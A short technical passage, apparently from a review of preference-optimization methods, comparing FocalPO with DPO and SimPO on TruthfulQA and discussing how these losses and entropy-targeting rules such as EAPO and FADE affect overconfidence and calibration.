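On TruthfulQA, which checks whether models repeat common misconceptions, FocalPO scored 59.7% with Llama and 55.0% with Mistral, compared with 56.3% and 53.1% for DPO, although SimPO reached 63.9% with Llama. Liu and colleagues also argue that FocalPO curbs overconfidence in wrong rankings, but they did not measure calibration, and the loss itself slightly favors overconfidence. If 70% of raters prefer one response, DPO's loss is lowest when s = 0.70, while FocalPO's is lowest at about 0.72.

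The "confidence" in ACE measures whether an answer has become more probable than it was under the reference model. This is different from calibration, because the answer can still be extremely unlikely. Rules that hold entropy near a target could make calibration worse. A model whose accuracy rises from 40% to 80% should usually become more certain of its answers, which lowers entropy, but EAPO and FADE can then reduce the model's certainty, whether or not that certainty is justified.
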